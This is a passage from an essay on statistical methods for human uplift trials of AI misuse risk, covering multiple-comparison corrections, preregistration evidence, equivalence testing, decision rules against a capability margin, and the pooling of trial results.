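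Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the Bonferroni correction was a mistake. He said it is meant for research that tries many unrelated comparisons with no clear hypothesis. In his view, this study had an obvious hypothesis, that access to a language model makes people more accurate, and one test of total accuracy would have addressed it. He called the result the opposite of p-hacking because a needless correction had hidden an effect, and he guessed that this was inadvertent. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the correction as the core of the public criticism and asked whether such studies should look beyond statistical significance.

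OpenAI has a reasonable defense. It had run dozens of tests, and correcting for multiple comparisons is standard practice. It used one-sided tests, which are more sensitive to uplift than two-sided ones. It published the gains and the footnote, and Marcus would have had much less to work with without them. OpenAI also raised the central objection itself, that common statistical methods guard mainly against false positives, while missing a real effect may do far more harm when the capability is dangerous. The company did not use the result to declare GPT-4 safe, and it called for more research.

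Marcus still seems to have the better argument about the test. Total accuracy is the natural way to measure whether the model helped people get the tasks right, and splitting the data from 100 people into 50 comparisons left little chance of detecting an effect.

Neither side could show whether OpenAI chose the correction for multiple comparisons before or after it saw the scores. The study had random assignment, detailed rubrics and blind grading, which all protect the scores, but OpenAI reported no registered plan and named no primary outcome. It also hadn't settled how much uplift would be worrying. It used a score of 8 out of 10 as its level of concern and reported results for other cut-offs in an appendix, but said more work was needed to set such a threshold. One sentence in a registered plan naming mean accuracy across the five tasks as the primary outcome would have prevented most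 of the argument. According to the company's own footnote, the result would then have been statistically significant.

### The temptation to overstate danger

There can also be pressure to exaggerate the risk, because a frightening result attracts attention and may help someone who wants money for safety research or stricter regulation. Gupta and colleagues mention an early classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues (2023), in which chatbots gave non-scientists information with dangerous uses. The exercise had no control arm, so it could not show how much the same people would have found with a search engine.

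Marcus's own essay shows how easily a critic can do this. Marcus wrote that experts were four times more likely to succeed at one of the five tasks with GPT-4, and found it shocking that OpenAI had not mentioned it. The figure comes from four successes among 25 experts with GPT-4 and one among 25 without it. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 35% of the time. The comparison also covers only one task, one group of participants and one cut-off score, and Marcus drew attention to it after seeing the results.

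He also pointed out that experts with the model did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the model arm happened to contain slightly better biologists, it would tend to lead on every task. He recommended a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test without a Bonferroni correction, which avoids both problems.

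### Whether to stop testing for significance

One response is to give up significance tests. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies. Its Los Alamos team thought researchers should instead describe in detail how a model changes what people do, partly because regulators and developers did not yet need a single yes-or-no answer.

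Rich description is valuable, particularly in a small pilot, but it doesn't remove the problem, because a researcher has even more freedom in choosing what to describe than in choosing a test. Hassler and Pohle recount that after the journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned p-values in 2015, Fricker and colleagues examined the papers it published the following year and found several with claims stronger than their data supported. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs an answer, whether or not the study was designed to give one.

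Amazon's trial, by contrast, used a numerical rule, which Gupta and colleagues applied to both new and revised plans. Requiring uplift in both kinds of plan, rather than either, makes a false alarm less likely but a missed effect more likely. In the chemical domain, the model's help with the operational side of revised plans came close to the threshold, while technical quality showed no uplift. The choice between "both" and "either" could therefore matter a great deal, so there is good reason to make it before seeing the scores.

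A written rule can still be open to interpretation. The paper says in one place that the material-uplift criterion determines the overall verdict, and in another that a model must also exceed several further criteria, including one for expert-level instruction. Both versions gave the same answer in this trial because the radiological domain met every criterion and the other three domains failed the main one. If a domain had met the main criterion but failed another, Amazon could have chosen either version.

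### Choices made before the trial begins

Researchers can also search for a convenient result before the official study starts. Vaccaro examined this problem in experiments that use AI agents as participants. The test case was *anchoring*, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number influence a later estimate. Vaccaro created 2,430 versions of one experiment by combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the arbitrary number and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting that number, five questions and two rules for handling outliers.

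The measured effect ranged from below zero, meaning that the agents moved away from the arbitrary number, to above 1. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. A researcher could pick among the versions to report that AI agents share the human bias, lack it, or have the reverse. The researcher could also pick three models that agreed and present them as a check on the finding.

Most of that spread comes from running different experiments, since only the outlier rule concerns the analysis of data already collected. One finished uplift trial could not yield 2,430 answers that differ so much. Human trials are also expensive, and Vaccaro argues that their cost limits this kind of search. But developers can run pilots cheaply, and they already have results from automated tests. A developer could pilot ten tasks, learn where its model helps least, and register a full trial of that task. It could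 then follow the registered plan exactly and still get a result that understated the danger.

Vaccaro's proposed template for registering experiments on AI agents would require researchers to disclose their pilot runs, including how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results influenced the final hypotheses. Researchers would also name the primary outcome, the exclusions, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting the result, and confirm that data collection had not begun. The template allows changes after a pilot if researchers have specified what would trigger them, such as switching to harder questions when accuracy exceeds 90%.

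For an uplift trial, the equivalent would be a list of every task the developer piloted, with each task's pilot results and the reason for keeping or dropping it. A developer could still leave a pilot off the list. Vaccaro accepts that researchers can lie on the form, but argues that a dated record makes lying riskier and easier to detect, especially if they also have to share their raw data.

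## Whether advance registration makes results more credible

Registering a plan doesn't change the data that a trial later produces. If registration makes a result more credible, it must be because it tells readers something about how the analysts reached it. The argument has four premises:

1. Data support a claim only if the test had a good chance of going against the claim, had the claim been false.
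2. An analyst who chooses among analyses after seeing the data can often find one that suits her claim, whether or not the claim is true.
3. Readers of a finished report usually can't tell whether she chose her analysis before or after she saw the data.
4. A dated plan that nobody can alter unnoticed lets them find out.

If all four hold, readers should trust a registered result more than an identical unregistered one.

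The philosopher Deborah Mayo developed the idea behind the first premise in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). She calls a test *severe* if it would probably have exposed a flaw in the claim, had there been one. Building on this idea, the psychologist Daniël Lakens argued in 2019 that the purpose of preregistration is to let other people judge how severe a test was. On this view, a registered test isn't necessarily more severe than an unregistered one. An analyst who writes her plan in a private notebook and follows it runs the same test as if she had registered it, but she can't prove to others that she kept to a plan made in advance.

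Statisticians disagree about the first premise, that the strength of evidence depends partly on which other analyses a researcher might have run. Many Bayesians reject it because they hold that evidence depends only on how probable the data are under each hypothesis. The disagreement matters less when an analyst reports one outcome and hides two others, because even a Bayesian reader then has to account for how the analyst chose which outcome to report.

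The second premise allows analysts to use the same data twice in some cases. In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) treat a ban on doing so as one of several popular claims that need formal scrutiny, and they accuse reformers of over-generalising. (One reformer protested in *The torture of straw men* that the disputed claims were only similar to the reformer's own.) Hassler and Pohle used the same lottery data to pick the number 13 and to test it, and their test was sound because it allowed for the other 48 numbers. Readers of an uplift trial can seldom make that allowance, because they don't know how many analyses the analysts had to choose from.

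### The same number by plan and by search

Suppose the 110-person trial recorded three outcomes: whether participants completed the task, how far they got in its early stages, and how long the first stage took. As before, 22 people completed the task with the model, compared with 11 without it (p = 0.02). Participants with the model also got further in the early stages, but they finished the first stage only slightly sooner (p = 0.30). Two analysts report this time difference as their main result and conclude that the trial found no significant uplift. One, the planner, had registered first-stage time as her primary outcome. The other, the searcher, had registered nothing, tested all three outcomes and reported the one with the weakest evidence of uplift.

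Suppose the model does help with all three outcomes, and each test has a 63% chance of detecting the uplift. The planner would miss it 37% of the time. The searcher can report "no significant uplift" whenever any of his three tests misses it, which would happen about 75% of the time if the outcomes were independent. Real outcomes are positively correlated, so his figure would be between 37% and 75%.

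Someone who cares about severity would therefore give the searcher's result less weight than the planner's, although both reports contain the same number. She wouldn't give the planner's result much weight either, because a method that misses a real effect more than a third of the time is a weak test for it. Registration did not strengthen the test.

*Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi et al., 2020) argues that a statistical test is only as informative as the theory and measurements behind it, and that registration improves neither. If the study's planner registers time saved on the first stage of an attack as the measure, that proves only that she chose it early. It is still a poor measure of danger, because an attacker may have months to carry out the attack and saving a few minutes on the first stage would matter little.

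This objection is serious for uplift research. Researchers have no established theory for choosing the task that best stands in for an attack, so any outcome they register will be somewhat arbitrary. Still, a reader who distrusts the sponsor has reason to prefer an arbitrary outcome chosen in advance to a convenient one chosen afterwards. If critics read the public plan, they can also object to a poorly chosen outcome while the researchers can still change it.

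The psychologist Mark Rubin made a different objection in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* (2020). He argued that readers can judge a result without a registered plan if researchers explain their reasoning, share their data and materials, and show how the conclusion holds up under other analyses. In the example, open records would expose both the planner and the searcher, since any reader could calculate that completion had doubled. Open data achieve more than registration here, because registration would have left the planner's bad choice of outcome in place. Open data also help readers find simple mistakes. Kelly and colleagues cite evidence that about a quarter of articles in fields that require data and code sharing contain non-trivial coding errors.

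Open data, however, don't reveal the tasks that a developer piloted and dropped. Vaccaro points out that shared code lets other people rerun only the analysis that the researchers settled on, and that busy reviewers rarely look for the alternatives. Readers who see a dozen analyses also need a way to combine them, or the developer can summarise them however it likes. Uplift trials also produce detailed plans for dangerous projects, which a developer can't safely post online. Unless an outsider gets confidential access to the records, Rubin's remedy is hardest to apply in the trials where a convenient interpretation could do the most harm.

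The two remedies can work together. Vaccaro suggests that researchers register a set of analyses and a rule for combining them, such as reporting the worst case. A developer could list all three outcomes in advance and promise to base its conclusion on whichever showed the most uplift. With three independent tests and no correction, this would raise the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%, but the developer could no longer play down the doubling by emphasizing the time difference.

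Lakens's narrow claim for preregistration seems to hold despite these objections. Preregistration lets a distrustful reader see how the analysts chose their test, which she often can't learn any other way. Whether researchers who preregister report different results is an empirical question.

### Results before and after registration

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. None of the earlier teams had registered their trials before publishing the results, while all the later teams had.

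This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain part of the drop. Kaplan and Irvin checked some of the alternatives. About 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo, so the drop wasn't due to more of the later trials comparing new drugs with effective old ones. Drug companies had supported 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more common. But routine heart care had also improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't show that registration caused the change.

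The funding dates weaken the case further. Kaplan and Irvin's list shows that 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Many of those teams probably registered after their trials had begun, though before they published.

Comparing outcomes within the later group is more revealing. Twelve of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in about half of the trials, close to the rate before 2000.

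Psychologists took up preregistration after a crisis of confidence in their field. *Comparing dream to reality* describes how researchers repeated 100 published studies. Of the original studies, 97 reported significant results, but only 36 of the replications did, and the average effect was half as large.

Some journals responded with *registered reports*, for which reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 randomly chosen ordinary psychology papers. The data supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

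The gap is large, but researchers choose which studies to submit as registered reports, and they may use the format to test riskier hypotheses or retest doubtful findings. The format also combines several safeguards, since reviewers can improve the plan and researchers know that a disappointing result won't prevent publication. Scheel and colleagues therefore suggest only that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain part of the gap. A developer that registers its own uplift trial gets neither outside review nor a promise of publication, so it can't expect the same benefit.

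### A registry entry or a detailed plan

The American Economic Association's registry offers a natural comparison between minimal and detailed registration. It requires only a minimal entry, and about half of researchers choose to attach a full analysis plan.

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They used the distribution of those results to estimate how many times more likely a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one, where a ratio of 1 would mean no publication bias.

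| Trials | Articles | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 231 | 1.67 |
| Preregistered | 83 | 1.65 |
| Preregistered without an analysis plan | 39 | 2.09 |
| Preregistered with an analysis plan | 44 | 1.38 |

They also counted the results just above and just below the 5% significance threshold. If researchers adjust their analyses until they reach significance, too many results will land just on the significant side. Preregistration alone made no detectable difference to the share of these borderline results that were significant. Among preregistered trials, that share was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers had attached an analysis plan.

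Incomplete, vague and late entries may explain why registration alone did so little. About a third of the estimates in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the researchers hadn't registered. Some entries named "health outcomes" rather than, say, the incidence of cardiac arrest, so almost any result would have fitted them. Brodeur and colleagues also counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered before it ended, and only 29 of the 83 were registered before they started.

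The finding about analysis plans is encouraging but fragile. It compares researchers who chose to write a plan with those who didn't, and careful people may be more likely to write one. The finding did not hold at the 10% significance threshold. When measured by the number of borderline results, trials with a plan did better than registered trials without one, but not significantly better than unregistered trials. Brodeur and colleagues had not planned this part of their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. They had registered a plan for the study as a whole, but concede that they can't prove they posted it before doing any analysis.

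They also doubt that the association would hold if journals made plans compulsory, since people who write a plan only because they must may write a useless one. Similarly, Klonsky (2024) argues in *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* that the badges some psychology journals award to preregistered papers have become a goal in themselves, and that researchers seeking them routinely break the rules and the spirit of preregistration. A developer that registers a trial mainly to reassure the public would face the same temptation.

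None of these studies randomly assigned researchers to register or not, so none isolates the effect of registration. Brodeur and colleagues cite related work with mixed results. Fang and Humphreys (2015) compared p-values in medical journals before and after the journals began requiring registration, and found no change near the significance cut-offs. Oostrom (2022) found that registration requirements reduced *sponsorship bias* in drug trials, the tendency of results to favour whoever paid for the trial.

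### Outcomes switched after registration

A registered plan can only constrain researchers if someone compares it with the report. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They checked whether each paper reported the outcomes listed in the protocol or registry entry that predated the trial. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change.

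Even by that lenient standard, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. Authors correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and they added 365 new outcomes without disclosing the additions. Reporting varied widely between journals. Authors in the *New England Journal of Medicine* correctly reported 96% of primary outcomes but fewer than half of secondary ones.

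Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. Two of the five journals rejected every letter. In one reply quoted in *COMPare*, the editors objected that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". Researchers do sometimes have good reason to change an outcome, but Goldacre and colleagues complained only about changes that the trial authors hadn't declared.

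The project counted discrepancies without judging whether they made the results look better. An earlier review, summarised by Goldacre and colleagues, covered 27 studies of outcome switching. The eight that examined the direction of the changes found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials. Outcomes are also reported selectively outside medicine. Brodeur and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2016) on survey experiments whose questionnaires are on record, where about 70% of the published studies left out some of the outcomes measured.

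These audits don't show whether researchers who register switch outcomes less often than researchers who don't. The switches could be counted only because the original outcomes were on record. That supports the argument for preregistration, but only for readers who check the reported outcomes against the record, which took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial.

### A retraction over preregistration claims

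Advocates of preregistration have had trouble following their own advice. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that 86% of the new findings in their project held up in replication, and credited practices such as large samples, preregistration and openness about methods. Their co-authors included the director of the Center for Open Science, a leading promoter of preregistration.

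*More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023) reports that Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer argued that an observational design couldn't show that these practices caused the high replication rate. Their published critique, *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, adds that the project originally set out to study something other than replicability, and that its authors had not preregistered the replicability analyses, although they claimed they had.

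The journal retracted the paper in September 2024 after investigating for more than seven months. *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024) quotes the reasons, which included the missing preregistration, outcomes and analyses chosen by people who already knew the data, and incomplete reporting. Jessica, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the investigation, searched the project's files for the pilot study preregistrations that the paper said existed and found only a handful. Reviewers had asked about the pilots before publication, but the journal published the paper anyway.

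One retraction is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a published paper's claim of preregistration can be untrue even when the authors are experts and the journal is prominent. The critics could establish this because the project's files were public. Readers cannot check from Amazon's paper alone that its criteria were set in advance.

Andrew Gelman, commenting on Jessica's account, wrote that preregistration can improve good science but can't turn bad science into good. He thinks its main benefit is indirect, because researchers have less reason to run a sloppy study if it's harder to get impressive results from one.

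### When the sponsor would welcome a null result

Gelman's reasoning and most of the evidence above rest on the assumption that an impressive result is one that shows an effect. Kaplan and Irvin, Scheel and colleagues, and Brodeur and colleagues all looked for signs that registration leads to fewer positive findings. If registration also restrains a developer that would rather find no uplift, registered uplift trials should report more uplift than unregistered ones, but there are too few trials to check this.

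Oostrom's finding is the most relevant because it concerns sponsors with money at stake, but those sponsors wanted their drugs to work. Registration would probably also restrain a sponsor that hopes to find no effect, because a plan removes options whichever result the analyst prefers. The size of the benefit is unknown.

A registered null result should reassure people less when the company reporting it wanted that result. When a drug company registers a trial and reports that its drug failed, readers can believe it partly because the company had every reason to report otherwise. An AI developer that reports no significant uplift is reporting what it hoped to find. Registration rules out the possibility that the analysts tried different analyses until they got this result, but the task may have been one where the model was never likely to help, or the trial may have been too small to detect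 a worrying effect.

Researchers can address the trial's size in the plan by stating its statistical power. Brodeur and colleagues found less publication bias in economics trials whose registrations discussed power, with a ratio of 1.38 against 1.77, though their count of borderline results showed no such difference. In an uplift trial, such a statement would be useful even if it did not change the researchers' conduct. A developer running the 110-person trial would have to disclose beforehand that the trial had only a 23% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%, and readers could then give a null result less weight.

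A plan can also make the trial somewhat more sensitive. Brodeur and colleagues mention that researchers who commit in advance to the direction of an effect can justify a one-sided test, which here would look only for improvement. This test would increase the 110-person trial's power to detect a doubling, from 63% to about 75%. Without a registered plan, readers might suspect the analysts of switching to a one-sided test to get a smaller p-value, although a developer hoping for a null result would be more tempted to switch to a two-sided test.

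The result that researchers want also affects which discrepancies a reader should look for between the plan and the report. Researchers who want an effect have reason to add outcomes that show one, like some of the 365 undeclared additions that COMPare found. A developer that wants a null result has more reason to leave out a registered outcome on which the model helped. In the planner's trial, the warning sign would be a report that never mentioned completion, even though the plan listed it as a secondary outcome.

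## From an estimate of uplift to a verdict on a threshold

A developer that has registered its outcomes and analysis can still choose, after seeing the estimate, what it means for its model. A decision rule prevents this if the developer settles four things before data collection: the estimand; the *margin*, which is the largest acceptable uplift; how confident the analysts must be to declare a verdict; and what the developer will do after each verdict.

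Suppose a developer wants to know how much more often novices complete a task within two days if they have its model, without safeguards, than if they have only the internet. It chooses the risk ratio as its measure, counts every participant in her original arm, sets a margin of 2 and requires 95% confidence. Its rule might look like this:

| Result | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The lower confidence bound is above 2 | Crossed | Release only with stronger safeguards |
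| The upper confidence bound is below 2 | Ruled out | Lighter safeguards are acceptable |
| 2 lies between the two bounds | Undetermined | Keep the stronger safeguards and run a larger trial |

Both bounds are one-sided, so each has about a 5% chance of falling on the wrong side of the true ratio.

*Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) describes a general procedure of this type, which tests whether an effect lies below, within or above limits researchers chose beforehand. An uplift rule needs only the upper limit, because a model that makes would-be attackers less successful gives no reason for extra safeguards.

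### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "ruled out"

To rule out a worrying uplift, analysts have to test against the margin instead of a ratio of 1. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* traces this approach to Hodges and Lehmann, who suggested in 1954 that researchers test whether two averages differ by more than the smallest difference of practical interest.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of test by where the confidence interval falls. For a ratio where higher is better, a new drug shows *superiority* if the whole interval is above 1, *non-inferiority* if it is above a margin set slightly below 1 so that any shortfall is tolerable, and *equivalence* if it is between two margins, one on each side of 1. The agency also describes *non-inferior safety*, showing that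 a drug doesn't raise the risk of a side effect by an unacceptable amount. A developer makes much the same claim when it says that its model falls short of a capability threshold.

Two hypothetical trials show how much these tests can differ. In the small one, 10 of 40 people succeed without the model and 14 of 40 with it. In the large one, the figures are 50 of 200 and 70 of 200. The success rates are 25% and 35% in both trials, so both have a risk ratio of 1.4.

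If *a* of the *n₁* people with the model succeed, and *b* of the *n₀* people without it, the usual approximation is:

standard error of ln(risk ratio) = √(1/*a* − 1/*n₁* + 1/*b* − 1/*n₀*)

one-sided 95% bounds = risk ratio × e^(±1.645 × standard error)

Analysts use the logarithm because chance variation in a ratio is lopsided, and taking the logarithm makes it roughly symmetrical. The small trial has a standard error of √(1/14 − 1/40 + 1/10 − 1/40), or about 0.35. Its upper bound is therefore 1.4 × e^(1.645 × 0.35), or about 2.5.

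| | Small trial | Large trial |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Standard error | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Lower bound | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Upper bound | 2.5 | 1.81 |
| Significant uplift? | No | Yes |
| Twofold uplift ruled out? | No | Yes |

With a margin of 2, the large trial is the reassuring one. It gives good evidence that the model helps but less than doubles the success rate, while the small trial is compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. A reader who relied on significance alone would draw the opposite conclusion and find the large trial alarming. The verdicts stay the same under the European convention, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side and gives upper bounds of about 2.8 for the small trial and 1.9 for the large one.

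These bounds account for chance but not for a badly run trial. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial with poor *assay sensitivity*, the ability to detect real differences, makes two treatments look more alike than they are. In a superiority test this makes a real effect harder to find, but in a test against a margin it can produce false reassurance. Vague instructions, bored participants or erratic graders could all reduce assay sensitivity in an uplift trial. Drug researchers can check for the problem by adding a third arm that receives a treatment already known to work. Uplift researchers could give a third arm a human expert to consult. If the expert made no measurable difference, the trial probably couldn't have detected help from the model.

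### Estimates, bounds, probabilities and costs

A developer could base its rule on the estimate alone, on confidence bounds, on the probability that the true uplift exceeds the margin, or on the expected loss from each decision. The table applies all four to the two trials above and to the earlier 110-person example, with a margin of 2 throughout.

| Basis for the verdict | 10 v 14 of 40 | 50 v 70 of 200 | 11 v 22 of 55 |
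|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Below the margin (1.4) | Below the margin (1.4) | At the margin (2.0) |
| Confidence bounds | Undetermined (0.79 to 2.5) | Ruled out (1.08 to 1.81) | Undetermined (1.2 to 3.4) |
| Probability that the true ratio exceeds 2 | 15% | 1% | 50% |
| How much costlier a miss must be to justify safeguards | More than 5.5 times | More than 90 times | More than equally costly |

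A rule based on the estimate alone is easy to state, but it treats a trial of 80 people like a trial of 400. If the true ratio were exactly 2, the rule would give each verdict about half the time. Amazon's rule required both a minimum difference and statistical significance, but it had no "undetermined" verdict, so a smaller trial would have been more likely to clear the model.

Confidence bounds account for the size of the trial, but they don't give the probability that the model exceeds the margin, which is what most people want to know. Bayesian statisticians calculate that probability by combining the data with a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each value was before the trial. The percentages in the table use a prior in which all values of the logarithm of the ratio are equally plausible.

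Other priors give different answers. A sceptic might expect a ratio of about 1, with a 95% chance that it lies between 0.5 and 2. Someone more worried might expect about 2, with a 95% chance that it lies between 1 and 4. After the small trial, the sceptic would put the chance of more than twofold uplift at about 2%, and the more worried person would put it at 23%. After the large trial, their estimates would be 0.2% and 2%. A developer using a Bayesian rule therefore has to fix the prior in advance. Otherwise it could pick a prior that gives the verdict it wants, particularly in a small trial, where the prior has more influence on the result.

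A rule based on expected loss also accounts for how bad each kind of error would be. If *p* is the probability that the model exceeds the margin, stronger safeguards are worth applying when *p* × (loss from a miss) is greater than (1 − *p*) × (loss from a false alarm). With a 15% probability, a miss has to be more than about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Nobody can put a reliable price on a biological attack, but the rule only requires a judgement about whether a miss would be at least six times as bad, and for that kind of harm most people would probably say yes. This simple version ignores how far above the margin the uplift might be, which a fuller calculation would include.

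### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

A false alarm may lead a developer to delay a useful product or add safeguards that block legitimate biologists and security researchers. Still, the developer can usually loosen safeguards later, but it can't undo an attack.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that uplift researchers should invert the usual priorities of behavioural science. It recommends at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift of concern, at a significance level of 0.05, with lenient corrections for multiple tests. If researchers find no significant uplift, they should run an equivalence test before claiming safety.

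Those settings make a miss and a false alarm equally likely, so they do not invert the priorities. A developer that wanted misses to be the rarer error could set the significance level at 0.20 and keep the 95% power. The trial would need only about 9% more participants than a conventional one with a 0.05 level and 80% power, because the looser significance level offsets most of the increase in sample size that the higher power requires.

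By contrast, Kelly and colleagues recommend requiring p below 0.005 for novel claims about AI. They allow looser thresholds for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people in each group. They also want researchers to label results by strength rather than sort them into significant and non-significant. A result like the large trial's, with a p-value of 0.03, would still fall short.

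*Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed the 0.005 level for claims of new discoveries in fields that used 0.05. Its argument depends on how often researchers test true hypotheses. If only one hypothesis is true for every ten that are false, at least a third of significant results at the 0.05 level are false positives, and the 0.005 level can cut that to about 5%. But developers build chatbots to help people with tasks, so the chance that one gives some help is presumably much higher than one in eleven.

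Benjamin and colleagues also accepted that the right significance threshold depends on how serious false positives are relative to false negatives, and stressed that they were proposing standards of evidence, "not standards for policy action". A verdict on a capability threshold is a policy action. Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) replied in *Justify your alpha* that no significance level should be universal, and that researchers should ideally weigh harms and benefits for each study and justify their chosen level before collecting data.

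A rough calculation with 1,000 hypothetical 110-person trials shows the drawback of using the stricter level in misuse research. In half of the trials, the model doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%, and in the other half it has no effect.

| Significance level | Doublings missed, out of 500 | False findings of uplift, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | About 185 | About 12 |
| 0.005 | About 350 | About 1 |

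The stricter level prevents about 11 false alarms and adds 165 misses, which is worthwhile only if a false alarm is about 15 times as bad as a miss. Larger trials would reduce the number of added misses, but Benjamin and colleagues calculate that keeping 80% power at the 0.005 level takes about 70% more participants.

The same strictness is useful when the claim is that a model is safe. To rule out twofold uplift, analysts assume the ratio is at least 2 and look for evidence against it, so a low significance level now protects against missing a real uplift of that size. For the large trial, the p-value against that assumption is about 0.01, which would rule out twofold uplift at the 0.05 level but leave the verdict "undetermined" at 0.005. A developer could reasonably demand strong evidence before declaring an uplift ruled out while treating much weaker evidence of uplift as a warning, which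 a single p-value threshold for every claim about AI would not allow.

### What a ratio hides

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio, which Anthropic has used in its own trials, as the main measure of uplift. They argue that it is easy to understand and lets readers compare studies with different outcomes. But it works poorly when almost nobody in the control arm succeeds.

Misuse researchers often want tasks that very few people, or none, can complete without AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends such tasks because a task that most of the control arm can do leaves little room for improvement. But when so few people in the control arm succeed, the ratio of success rates is imprecise. If 4 of 55 people succeed with the model and 1 of 55 without it, the ratio is 4, with bounds from about 0.7 to 24. One more success in the control arm would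 reduce the ratio to 2.

If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That makes sense if people can't do the task unaided, but a trial with no control successes doesn't establish that they can't. If none of 55 control participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%. And if only one person in the whole trial succeeds, there is an even chance that she is in the model arm even if the model is useless, in which case a rule that treated every infinite ratio as a crossing would wrongly conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

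Ratios also mislead when the control arm does well. If 60% of people succeed without the model, the ratio can't exceed 1.67, because no more than 100% can succeed with it. A developer with a margin of 2 could then never find that its model had crossed the threshold. In the Los Alamos pilot, which had five people in each arm, one person succeeded without the model and three with it on the first attempt, a ratio of 3. After a second attempt, the totals were three and four, a ratio of 1.33. By the formula above, which is rough for such small numbers, the upper bound after two attempts is about 2.7. Someone with a margin of 5 could therefore claim to have ruled out fivefold uplift with ten participants, some of whom had received help from staff when they got stuck.

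The ratio between two graded scores also depends on where the rubric's scale starts, which is arbitrary. If average scores rise from 2 to 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, the ratio is 2. On a scale from 1 to 11, the same plans would average 3 and 5, and the ratio would be 1.67. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say that ratios remain comparable whatever the underlying measure.

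A safer rule for yes-or-no outcomes would set one margin for the ratio and another for the difference in percentage points, and require the developer to rule out both. The developer could also specify a range for the control arm's success rate, say 5% to 40%, and rule nothing out if the rate falls outside it.

### Several trials, one verdict

Developers seldom have only one result. If they run three trials like the small one, none will show significant uplift, and someone who judged each trial separately would report three null results. Combined, the trials have 30 successes among 120 people without the model and 42 among 120 with it. The bounds narrow to about 1.01 and 1.95, which is barely enough to show significant uplift and to rule out a doubling.

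Pooling of this kind makes sense when the trials test the same model on nearly the same task. The analysts should compare the arms within each trial before combining the results, so that a trial with unusually skilled participants doesn't distort the total. They also need to decide in advance which trials count, or the developer could add another trial whenever the pooled result was unfavorable.

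When trials cover different tasks, averaging their results can hide a serious risk. A large uplift on one task, averaged with three small ones, could fall below the margin, even though an attacker would use the route where the model helped most. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to misuse doesn't rule it out on routes that nobody studied.

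The developer could instead require each task to pass separately. If it declares uplift ruled out only when all four tasks pass at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly clearing a model that exceeds the margin on any of them is still at most 5%, so it doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. However, requiring every task to pass lowers the chance of clearing a harmless model. If each task has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, all four pass only 41% of the time. The developer does need a correction if it declares the threshold crossed when any one task exceeds the margin.

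Automated tests are harder to combine with trials because they don't measure human performance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using existing trials to estimate how uplift rises with scores on standard tests, then predicting each new model's uplift and running a human trial if the prediction is too high. This could save months, but it needs many comparable trials, and few exist. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial gave weaker results than the tests had suggested, and they think such tests may overstate how useful models are to novices. For now, a developer might let automated tests trigger a trial or stronger safeguards, but not overrule a trial that found uplift.

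### When the trial leaves the question open

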